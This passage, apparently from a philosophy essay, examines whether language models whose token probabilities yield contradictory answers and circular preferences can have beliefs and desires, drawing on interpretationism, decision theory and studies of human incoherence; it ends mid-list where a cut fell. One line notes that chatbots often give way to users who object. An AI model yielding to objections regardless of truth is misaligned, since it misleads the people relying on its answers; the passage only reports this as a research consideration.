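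Direct measurements of choices show more uncertainty. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, and each model faced 12 sets of 21 pairs. A set passed if the model followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. Only 8 of the 60 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. The test is strict, since one doubtful pair is enough to fail a set, and all five models answered without reasoning. Even so, the results give Goldstein good evidence that uncertainty about preferences can survive the training of a modern chatbot.

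Uncertainty also depends on the question. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), GPT-4o mini behaved deterministically on a task about coin flips, but every model tested gave varying estimates of how long a person of a given age would live. These estimates resemble the forecasts in Goldstein's argument. A model that gives the same answer every time under greedy selection isn't necessarily certain of it, a point that *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) makes about models picking numbers. Greedy selection repeats an answer with a probability of 0.51 as consistently as one with a probability of 0.99.

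### Models that reason before they answer

In Goldstein's derivations, the model answers the question directly. Many current models first write out reasoning, which becomes part of the context for the answer. In the football example, a model asked for Red's chances could list its three hypotheses, multiply each figure by its weight and add up the results. The most probable continuation of that calculation is "21%", which the model could never output when it had to pick one of the hypotheses. So a model can calculate an expected value by repeatedly predicting the next word.

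Reasoning can make a model's answers coherent, but only if the model starts from the same figures in each conversation. If it samples one set of figures when asked about Red and another when asked about "Red or Blue", its answers may not add up even if each calculation is correct.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the exponential formula for a model's entire output, including its reasoning and its answer. If the reward depends only on the final choice, the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in "poem" follows the same formula. In that case, the argument against circles also applies to reasoning models trained by reward, with the same exception for strong original leanings.

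The evidence so far is mixed. Among the findings that *Revealed Rationality* reviews, Tak and colleagues report that models using extra reasoning tokens follow the axioms of expected utility substantially better, but Paleka and colleagues report substantial inconsistencies between related forecasts even when models reason at length.

### What coherent outputs would cost

Goldstein considers two ways a model could avoid incoherent outputs by having what he calls deviant token probabilities. It could give up either semantic coherence or uncertainty.

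The model would give up semantic coherence by treating some questions as primary and fitting its other answers to them. In the yes-or-no example, it answers that Red won't win and that Blue won't win. It would then lower its probability for "Red or Blue" from 0.8 to below one half and answer no to that too. Goldstein doubts that the model can simply treat short claims as primary and compound ones as secondary. If Red, Blue and Green were the only possible champions, answering no about Red and Blue would commit the model to saying that Green will win, which is as simple a claim as the others. He leaves open whether any procedure could work for a whole language.

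Goldstein's main objection is that the model would predict text less well, since what people write mostly follows the logic the model would break. The increase in error varies a great deal. Error is usually measured as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. If 80 per cent of the answers in the text are "yes" and the model lowers its probability for "yes" from 0.8 to 0.49, its error rises from 0.50 to 0.71. To break the circle among the three tasks, it need only lower one probability from 0.6 to 0.49, which raises its error on that question from 0.673 to 0.697. The objection is therefore serious for assertions but weak for circular preferences, at least where the margins are as narrow as in Goldstein's example.

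The other way is for the model to be certain of its answers about likelihoods and preferences. An earlier layer of the network might hold the three hypotheses and average them, and the last layer would put all its probability on the result. Goldstein accepts that such a model is conceivable but replies that it would predict people's varied answers badly.

Both replies measure what is lost in terms of accuracy in predicting text. That is the right measure for a model trained only to predict, but reward training deliberately gives up some of this accuracy for other things, which could include coherence. *Revealed Rationality* proposes training for coherence directly, with penalties that are zero only if the model's answers are coherent. For stated probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit that a bookmaker could make per dollar of possible payout. A model that gives probabilities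 of 30, 40 and 30 per cent for Red, Blue and "Red or Blue" would lose 40 dollars on three bets with payouts of 100 dollars each, a penalty of about 0.13. A developer can calculate this without knowing who won the league. Coherence can also improve as a side effect of other training. Chandak and colleagues, whom the paper cites, rewarded a model for forecasting real events and found that its forecasts became less exploitable.

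Goldstein's proof is therefore conditional. A model that answers related questions in separate conversations will contradict itself if it is uncertain enough, and its choices will be circular if its uncertainty is spread over rankings that conflict in the right pattern. Knowing that a trained chatbot predicts the next word isn't enough to tell whether it meets these conditions. Researchers have to measure how its probabilities are distributed for each kind of question, while letting it reason as it normally would.

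## How much coherence interpretationism demands

Goldstein's argument threatens interpretationists most directly, because they attribute beliefs and desires based only on a system's behaviour. But they disagree about how coherent that behaviour must be.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. She notices that he makes a certain sound when it rains. To conclude that the sound means "it is raining", she has to assume that he believes it is raining, but she can't ask him what he believes until she understands his words. Davidson, as quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, held that she must work out a theory of his beliefs and a theory of his meanings at the same time.

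She has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things and mostly consistent. If her translation had him both affirming and denying that it was raining in almost every conversation, she would have good reason to think the translation was wrong. Davidson concluded that we can make sense of a contradiction or a mistake only against a background of beliefs that are largely coherent and true. If we cannot interpret a creature as having such a background, we have no reason to think it believes anything. If he is right, the second step of the three-step argument is true.

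David Lewis posed a similar problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), where he asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed a set of constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his actions and that they should be ones a person with his history could reasonably have. The second constraint is hard to apply to a language model. Its history consists largely of text by people who disagree with one another, so it's unclear which of their opinions it would be reasonable for the model to have.

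In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett held that anything really is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires lets us make many reliable predictions about its behaviour. He called this method the intentional stance. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, illustrates it with a chess computer. Its opponent can't predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, and knowing that it was designed to play chess doesn't help much either. The practical method is to assume that it wants to win, work out what it takes the position to be, and expect it to make a sensible move.

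The intentional stance can succeed without predicting everything. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett compared beliefs and desires to a row of black bars in a picture speckled with random dots. "Bars, with some noise" is a much shorter description than a list of every dot, and it is useful even though it gets some dots wrong. If the picture is speckled enough, it no longer contains any bars.

### The strictest version

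The most demanding interpretationists would require behaviour that fits decision theory exactly. They can appeal to Frank Ramsey's 1926 method for calculating a person's credences and utilities from her choices alone.

Suppose a woman prefers writing a poem to playing chess, and playing chess to translating a letter. The scale is arbitrary, so let the poem have a utility of 100 and the letter 0. Ramsey first needs an event that the woman thinks has a 50% chance of happening and doesn't care about in itself. A coin toss will do if she is indifferent between "poem if heads, letter if tails" and the reverse. If she is also indifferent between either gamble and playing chess, chess has a utility of 50. Similar gambles determine the utilities of other things.

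Ramsey can then measure her credences. Suppose she is indifferent between "poem if it rains tomorrow, letter if it doesn't" and a task with a utility of 30. If her credence in rain is c, the gamble has an expected utility of 100c, so c must be 0.3.

Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, they match the expected utilities given by exactly one set of credences and one utility function, apart from the choice of scale. On what Goldstein calls the radical view, having credences and utilities is just having preferences that can be represented this way.

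The method fails if even one set of preferences is circular, because the poem would need a higher utility than its own. The theorem also concerns all of a person's preferences together, so on the radical view, a man with circular preferences among three drinks would have no credences about anything, even whether he was in a café. Goldstein agrees that this view is too strict.

### Decision theories that allow circles

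One way to relax the requirement is to use a decision theory that describes people better. Goldstein considers two such theories and finds that neither allows intransitive preferences.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

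utility of worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of better outcome − utility of worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p², an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth 25. Both theories give each option a single value, and preferences that follow such values cannot form a circle. A small exception is the editing stage that Kahneman and Tversky also described, in which people simplify the options before valuing them. They noted that ignoring small differences at this stage can make choices intransitive.

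Other theories do allow circles. In the regret theory of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1982), what someone feels about an outcome depends on what she would have had if she had chosen differently. Suppose Red, Blue and Green are the only possible champions, each with a probability of one third, and three vouchers pay these amounts in dollars:

| Voucher | Red wins | Blue wins | Green wins |
|---|---|---|---|
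| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 |

If she chooses A over B, she will be 10 dollars better off if Red or Blue wins but will miss out on 20 dollars if Green wins. If missing out on 20 dollars bothers her more than twice as much as missing out on 10, she will prefer B to A. The same reasoning makes her prefer C to B and A to C. Her preferences are then circular, even though her credences obey the axioms of probability and she always wants more money. Loomes and Sugden did not regard such preferences as irrational.

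Tversky had described another such theory in 1969, the additive difference model, in which people compare two options feature by feature, adjust the size of each difference, and add up the results. Three flats might have rents of 1,000, 1,040 and 1,080 dollars and floor areas of 50, 55 and 60 square metres. Someone who ignores rent differences below 50 dollars will prefer the second flat to the first and the third to the second, because each is larger. But he may prefer the first to the third, because the extra space isn't worth another 80 dollars to him.

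So Goldstein is broadly right about the two theories he names, but his point does not extend to decision theory in general. Greedy selection in his own example closely resembles Tversky's model. If we treat each of the four rankings as a feature, we can compare the poem with chess by adding the weights of the rankings that favour the poem and subtracting the others: 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. The model picks the poem because the total is positive. Tversky's model can also reflect how much better one option is on a feature, while greedy selection depends only on which is better.

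So far, this is a weak defence of attributing desires to the model. The weights just redescribe the model's token probabilities, and any semantically coherent model would fit the same scheme. The description would be informative if the features were something like how creative or difficult a task is, because we could then predict the model's choices among new tasks.

### The closest fit

Interpretationists can also keep standard decision theory and accept an imperfect fit with a person's choices. On this version, which Goldstein draws from a 1983 paper by Lewis, a person's credences and utilities are the most natural ones that approximately match her choices. Requiring naturalness rules out contrived assignments, such as a utility function that values each task only on the days when she chooses it.

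Goldstein illustrates an imperfect fit with an imaginary organism. In each decision, it has a 95 per cent chance of maximizing expected utility and a 5 per cent chance of choosing at random. Between two options, a random choice is right half the time, so the organism takes the better option 97.5 per cent of the time. Its pairwise choices among three tasks will form a circle about 2.4 per cent of the time, but the best way to predict it is still to learn what it believes and wants.

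Not every incoherent system is so predictable. Suppose we try to predict a system's choices among the three tasks from whichever single ranking fits them best. Averaged over the three pairs, and with the models sampling their answers, the success rates are:

| System | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Goldstein's organism | 97.5% |
| The reward-trained model with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1 | 78% |
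| Goldstein's model with four rankings | 53% |
| Coin tosses | 50% |

For the model with four rankings, the best ranking predicts its choices hardly better than chance, so on the tolerant version of interpretationism, the model has no real preferences among these tasks. It might still have preferences about other things, since interpretationism considers a system's choices as a whole.

Goldstein leaves open how much coherence is enough. In discussing dispositionalism, he suggests that models might need to behave coherently only as often as people do, and interpretationists could adopt the same standard.

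### Noise, bias or token probabilities

Goldstein's main argument against the tolerant version is that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires because these explain behaviour well, so a better explanation without them would remove the reason for attributing them.

He thinks that human lapses don't provide such an explanation. Some lapses are noise, like the organism's random choices. Many small disturbances cause them, and we can't usefully say more than that. Others come from specific biases that psychologists can describe. In both cases, the full account of what the person does still includes her beliefs and desires, along with the noise or bias.

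He thinks a language model's lapses are different because we know exactly what produces them. The model outputs text according to its token probabilities, which explains both its coherent and incoherent answers, so we don't need to suppose that it is pursuing something and sometimes failing.

Interpretationists accept this form of argument in other cases. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, hold that beliefs and desires explain behaviour well when the predictions they give are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" does not meet the second condition, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, would have no beliefs even if it fooled someone for an hour, because treating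 it as a lookup table would predict its replies better, including its mistakes.

Goldstein's argument therefore depends on whether explaining a language model's outputs by token probabilities is like the explanation of ELIZA. It might be more like explaining human action by the firing of neurons, which most people don't regard as a reason to stop attributing beliefs to humans.

### Whether the explanations compete

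In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a lower-level explanation displaces an explanation in terms of belief only if it conflicts with that explanation and is better. A neuroscientist might explain why a man bought a coffee by tracing signals through his brain, but that wouldn't show that he didn't want coffee. Anyone who thinks that next-token prediction rules out a model's desires has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out human desires.

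Dennett had made a related point in "True Believers", where he imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. But unless they also see him as someone who wants to buy the shares, they miss that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way.

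Goldstein could reply that token probabilities are much easier to use than neurons. A probability of 0.6 for "poem" and 0.4 for "chess" is simple and directly relevant to the answer. He also says there is plenty to learn about where such probabilities come from and what laws they follow.

But using token probabilities to predict a model's output requires finding them first. ELIZA's rules are short enough for a person to read and apply. Nobody can work out a large model's token probabilities by reading its weights, and running the model to get them is closer to observing its behaviour than to explaining it. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a model given the information that Lu is a professor of French history. It will then generate text saying that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this easily by supposing that the model believes the information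 it was given. Even if it also generates, without evidence, the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that incoherence could defeat explanations that attribute beliefs to a model. If the model's answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would be useless. If its answers about everything were that inconsistent, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs.

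### What explains the probabilities

Grzankowski and colleagues also object that "it predicts the next token" is uninformative because it fits any output. We can't use that description to predict whether a model will pass a new test of keeping track of what a character in a story falsely believes. The hypothesis that the model has a general ability to represent other people's beliefs predicts that it will pass, so the test could show the hypothesis to be wrong.

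Goldstein appeals to particular token probabilities, which is more informative. But we could explain his organism's behaviour in the same way, by saying that it follows its choice probabilities, 0.975 for one option and 0.025 for the other. That would be true, but it would leave out that the more probable option always has the higher expected utility. If a language model had the same probabilities for the same choices and sampled from them, it would behave exactly as the organism does. So if the organism's behaviour is good evidence of desires, the model's should be too.

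Saying that a model gave an answer because it was probable therefore doesn't explain why it was probable. In a model trained for reward, the probabilities may depend on a single number for each option, as in the exponential formula. If so, the model's token probabilities are what we would expect from an agent with a certain utility function and some noise, and explaining its answers by those probabilities is compatible with explaining them by a utility function.

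The models that Buchanan and Foster tested on investments largely followed a simple utility function but tended to favour the first option. This is close to the combination of value-seeking and specific bias that Goldstein finds in people.

Some other failures of language models, though not cases of circular preference, also have more specific explanations than "it followed its token probabilities". Grzankowski and colleagues mention models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like a problem with eyesight than a problem with reasoning. They also discuss a riddle about a surgeon who says "that boy is my son" after the boy's father has died in a crash. Models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother even when the riddle makes clear that the surgeon is a man. They probably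 match the question to a familiar one too quickly, much as people do when they say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark without noticing that it was Noah's.

Goldstein's best answer is probably to explain where a text predictor's probabilities come from. If 60 per cent of writers prefer the poem and 40 per cent prefer chess, a good predictor will give "poem" a probability of 0.6 because the writers differ, and we need not suppose that it wants to write the poem. This explanation implies that the model's answers will be divided where people's are and will change if the mix of writers changes. If a model behaves this way, attributing a preference to it adds nothing, but the explanation is incomplete if a single utility function predicts the model's choices better than the division of opinion in its training text does.

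So the argument is strongest for pure text predictors and for questions that later training doesn't affect. It can't show in advance that every next-word predictor lacks desires.

### Evidence from invented names

Some interpretationists go further and argue that beliefs and desires explain otherwise puzzling facts about language models. Lederman and Mahowald use the example of names that a model makes up.

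Lederman and Mahowald start from the opposing view that a language model is like a photocopier, which passes on meaning without having any beliefs. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because it was copied from the text of an author who meant him. They argue that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning in a similar way. The words come from human text, and the model combines them as it does because the text it learned from was intelligible.

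That account doesn't work for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and use it to state facts about that person. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory that goes back to Saul Kripke, people who introduce a name must intend it to refer to someone. If the model had such an intention, that would explain how the name refers to Robespierre.

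Perhaps the intention belongs to someone else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate answers in training, the developers, the user and the reader. To argue that it isn't the user's, they imagine a machine that generates prompts at random and happens to produce the same request. The name would seem to refer just as well, though no user had intended anything. To argue that it isn't the reader's, they imagine a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before wet weather. A listener could learn something from the croak, but it wouldn't be a word.

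They present this as some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions, though they have some sympathy for the alternative that the invented names don't refer to anything. It isn't strong evidence against Goldstein's argument, because the model introduces and uses a name within a single conversation, whereas the incoherence he describes appears between conversations.

*AI Wellbeing* also uses interpretationism to support attributing beliefs and desires, but to language agents that keep their goals and observations in stored text. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what they wanted to do there. Without the goal, these conversations would have little in common. Because the stored text preserves the goal between conversations, the example doesn't show whether a language model without such text has stable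 desires.

### A model with only one desire

Frankish accepts the intentional stance but doubts that a chatbot wants most of the things it appears to want. People tell each other things because they need cooperation, while a language model has no needs that informing or persuading someone would satisfy. He therefore attributes a single basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game.

The aim of the chat game is to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. They should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the user asks for something else, such as fiction. Like a chatbot, a chess computer has no needs, and Frankish thinks the simplest motive to attribute to it is a desire to play chess. Similarly, a chatbot that says "I would rather write the poem" is making a move in the chat game. It isn't asserting anything, and it need not want to write a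 poem.

If the three answers in the opening case are moves in three separate games, they don't form a circle of conflicting desires, because the model has one desire, to play, and each answer satisfies it. Similarly, if the model names prices in the casino only because the game requires them, its trades wouldn't reveal its values. Goldstein allows for something like this when he discusses whether an agent inside the network would care about winning money in his casino.

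However, the desire explains very little about these answers. It predicts that the model will name one of the two tasks, but not which one, since either would be a cooperative reply. Goldstein can say that token probabilities predict the choice better.

Frankish's proposal also does not resolve the problem of contradictory beliefs. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then used this answer in replying to other questions, such as where Balzac's bride was that day and which town an admirer of his should visit. Frankish concludes that it believed Balzac was married there, and he is willing to attribute millions of such beliefs to it. On his account, the model gives this answer because it believes that the answer is true and that a true answer is a good move in the conversation. But in another trial it answered Paris. Contradictory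 sentences need not express beliefs when the conversation calls for fiction or role play, but in a factual conversation they count against a stable belief.

Frankish argues that the even narrower aim of predicting the next word would be a poor basis for predicting the model's behavior. We would have to attribute detailed beliefs about word sequences to the model, and in practice that would be no better than describing how engineers designed and trained it. He also argues that we shouldn't treat people as mere players of the chat game, because what they say fits with a great deal that they do outside conversation, and explaining all of it requires many more desires. By the same reasoning, a model that books flights or edits files might have more desires than one that only chats, if its actions and words fit together.

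Chalmers avoids the question of what genuine belief requires by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining. Genuine belief might require more, such as consciousness. This lets people explain a chatbot's behaviour without settling whether it has a mind. But the objection from incoherence still applies, because a system has no quasi-beliefs if no set of beliefs and desires can make sense of its behaviour.

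## What incoherent people show about belief and desire

People contradict themselves, state probabilities that break the axioms of probability, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, yet hardly anyone concludes that they have no beliefs or desires. If incoherence ruled out a mind, the three-step argument would show that people have no beliefs or desires either. Researchers who study models also give this reply. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) retells an exchange in which the audience objects to the word "beliefs" and the speaker answers that the probabilities people give often don't obey the axioms either.

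How well the reply works depends on how incoherent people are, and the evidence about circular choices is less clear than people often assume.

### Circular choices

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Each time, they chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory doesn't describe people's preferences even approximately.

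But each student answered each question only once, so some of the circular preferences could come from wavering. The group preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. If 62 people had answered each question at random in these proportions, about 19 of them would have shown the same circular preference.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) screened 18 Harvard students, picked eight who seemed likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. The gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1 in 24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. He showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so a small difference was easy to ignore.

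For six of the eight students, the choices they made more than half the time formed a circle. When two gambles were next to each other in the series, one student chose the larger prize between 75 and 85 per cent of the time. When the gambles were from opposite ends of the series, 85 per cent of the time he chose the one with the better chance of winning. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

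In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that such results don't show circular preferences. In their example, an adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days. A student regularly offers her a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and she always picks the one nearer to where she taught that day. Her ranking by distance is transitive every day, but over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

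They tested whether people's choices could come from transitive rankings that vary in this way. Only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from that pattern. They then repeated his experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices departed significantly, both from the same person. They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies, including May's, and found four significant departures, about as many as chance would produce. They put less weight on the pooled answers because people in some of those studies could remember or even revise their earlier choices.

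Some people may still have circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same choices. Psychologists are also still studying the apparent violations of transitivity, and Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare two kinds of explanation for them. But anyone who defends language models by saying that people's preferences are circular is relying on weak evidence.

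The reanalysis also helps the defence. If Goldstein's model with four rankings samples its answers, it too draws each choice from one of several transitive rankings. If people's preferences vary like this and they still have desires, then variation alone can't show that the model has none. But the adviser's ranking changes from day to day because she has a constant aim, to walk as little as possible, and the model may have no such aim.

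### Errors about probability

Human errors about probability are easier to establish. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

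Preferences or opinions that vary from day to day can't explain this result, because each student compared both statements in a single answer. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but more than half of a new group still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".

The usual explanation of these students' mistake is that they believed Linda resembled a typical feminist much more than a typical bank teller, and that they judged probability by resemblance. So it would be odd to conclude that they had no beliefs about her.

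### Incoherence that looks reasonable

Inconsistent beliefs can even seem reasonable. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, a careful historian believes each of the 100 claims in her book. She also believes what she writes in the preface, that the book surely contains an error. Her 101 beliefs can't all be true. But suppose she has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and treats the claims as independent. Her credence that all 100 are true should then be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she is right to expect an error.

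The three answers about Red and Blue are inconsistent in much the same way, but the model is far less confident of them. Goldstein discusses Clayton Littlejohn and Julien Dutant, who think inconsistent beliefs can be rational if the person is confident that they know each one. They don't extend this to someone who is confident that they *don't* know, such as a person who believes of each lottery ticket that it will lose. A model that gives "Red won't win" a probability of only 0.6 is closer to the lottery case. But this affects whether the beliefs are rational, not whether the model has them, since people can hold inconsistent beliefs on poor evidence.

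Some philosophers defend circular preferences too. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred, whose preferences among three lunches form a circle for the same reason as the preferences among the three flats. He ignores a price difference of 2 dollars but not one of 4. Baumann argues that Fred isn't irrational, because two ordinary facts explain the circle: he cares about both price and taste, and large price differences matter disproportionately more to him than small ones.

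Baumann contrasts him with Kurt, who has circular preferences among three fruits even though he cares only about their taste. Baumann thinks that transitivity does apply in this case, and he attributes the circularity to some kind of irrationality. He still finds it hard to see why anyone would deny that Kurt has preferences.

Donald Davidson held a stricter view. He compared "prefers" with "longer than". If length weren't transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, and he thought we should likewise interpret people's preferences as transitive if we possibly can. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, reports a reply from Paul Anand, who compares preferences to matches between sports teams, where a low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the champions. Veit thinks that no single theory of rationality could settle the matter, and that assuming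 transitivity is useful for some purposes and misleading for others.

Even if circular preferences are acceptable, losing money to a money pump is not. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses Chrisoula Andreou's view that people with circular preferences should sometimes choose against them. The standard example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who receives money each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the present one, but he prefers the first setting to the last, which is agonizing. Andreou thinks he can rationally have these preferences as long as he stops in time.

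Thoma suggests a rule that lets someone keep circular preferences without being money-pumped. They should never end up with an option if they prefer another available option that compares at least as well with all the rest. Ending up with the poem minus a cent breaks the rule, because the poem itself is better and compares just as well with chess and the letter. Following the rule requires considering the whole series of choices, which a model can't do if each choice comes in a fresh conversation.

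### How little rationality is enough

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no real believer could be perfectly consistent. To check 138 independent propositions for consistency with a truth table, a computer would have to go through 2¹³⁸ lines. Even if it checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, checking them all would take longer than the universe has existed.

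Cherniak therefore set a much lower minimum. A believer must do some of the things its beliefs and desires make appropriate, and sometimes remove inconsistencies. He also pointed out that people have few of their beliefs in mind at any moment, so two conflicting beliefs can last for years if they never come up together. In one of his examples, a man who knows that flames ignite petrol strikes a match to look into a fuel tank.

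A language model's conflicting answers in separate conversations never appear together unless someone puts them side by side. If a user does this, the model may well notice the conflict and withdraw one answer, which is the kind of repair Cherniak requires. But the repair lasts only as long as the conversation, while a person who notices a contradiction will usually remember it. So whether the model meets Cherniak's minimum depends on whether a temporary repair is enough.

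Stephen Stich denied that people need a minimum of rationality to have beliefs. He argued that we work out what others believe by comparing them with ourselves. The stranger someone's reasoning is, the harder it becomes to put their beliefs into our words, but this difficulty reflects the limits of our descriptions and doesn't show that they have no beliefs. He gave the example of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We naturally say that the boy believes he has given the right change, and perhaps that he thinks 25 minus 12 is 11. Dennett replied that in such cases the question of what the boy believes about the sum may have no exact answer.

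If Stich is right, the second step of the three-step argument is false. But that would not automatically make language models believers. A chatbot's single answer is easy to understand as a person's, but a person who confidently gave opposite answers to the same question within a minute, and never noticed, would be very unlike us.

### Competence and performance

Goldstein accepts that people are incoherent but thinks their incoherence is of a different kind from a next-word predictor's. He relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky made famous in linguistics. A speaker's competence is her knowledge of her language, and her performance is what she says and understands. If she is tired and loses track of a long sentence, her performance suffers but her competence doesn't. Goldstein thinks people similarly have an underlying psychology that is capable of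 coherence, and that noise and bias sometimes interfere with it. He thinks a next-word predictor has no such psychology, since it only follows its token probabilities.

We need evidence for this competence besides the disputed answers, or we are simply assuming that people have it. Tversky and Kahneman found some when they asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second question, although the second percentage can't exceed the first. When they asked another group how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the error. The new wording doesn't teach anyone probability theory, so many people must have had the necessary understanding and failed to use it.

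Other findings are weaker evidence for the competence. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda, the correct one and one that appealed to resemblance, and 65 per cent found the resemblance argument more convincing. Noise isn't always a good explanation of human choices either. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a study in which Sopher and Gigliotti explained circular choices as transitive preferences plus errors, but had to assume large error rates, some above 25 per cent. Goldstein's imaginary organism makes the wrong choice only 2.5 per cent of the time. People often choose each of two options about half the time, and calling half of those choices errors is not very informative.

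Researchers can look for the same kind of evidence in language models. If a model has a competence that it sometimes fails to use, its answers should become more coherent when the wording makes the logical relations clear or when the model has room to reason. Some findings already described fit this prediction. Extra reasoning made some models follow the axioms of expected utility more closely, and Buchanan and Foster found that a simple utility function explained most of the variation in models' investment choices once they averaged over the order of the options.

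A model correcting itself after a user points out a contradiction is weaker evidence, because chatbots often give way to users who object. To rule out mere deference, a researcher would have to show that the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The test should also use unfamiliar problems, because the Linda problem appears in so many books and articles that a model could answer it correctly from memory.

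Goldstein could reply that a text predictor does better with clearer wording only because the people it learned from do. That may be true, but it explains where the model got the ability and doesn't show that the model lacks it. If the improvement carries over to new problems, we have about as much reason to credit the model with a competence as we have to credit people with one. If it doesn't, Goldstein's contrast holds.

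### Belief by degree and by topic

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version of dispositionalism on which a person believes something if she fits closely enough the stereotype of someone who believes it. The stereotype covers behaviour, reasoning and experience. In one of his examples, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when she wants a beer and say yes if asked whether there is any. If she learns that Jennifer is in the kitchen, she will conclude that Jennifer is near some beer. If the fridge turns out to be empty, she will feel surprised.

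A person can fit only part of the stereotype for a belief, which Schwitzgebel calls "in-between" believing. One of his examples is Juliet, a professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent and can defend the claim well. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and she expects less of black students' work. Schwitzgebel thinks it is misleading to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't, and that once we have described how she tends to speak, judge and react, there is no further fact to discover. In a simpler case, a man who is gradually forgetting an old roommate's surname may recall it on some days and only recognize it in a list on others.

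Language models may have no experiences at all, so Schwitzgebel introduced a separate term, "belief*", which covers only behaviour and reasoning. A model believes* something if it meets four conditions:

- It consistently affirms the claim when asked directly.
- It often affirms or relies on the claim when it is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies the claim or says that it doesn't know.
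- It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from the claim when they matter.

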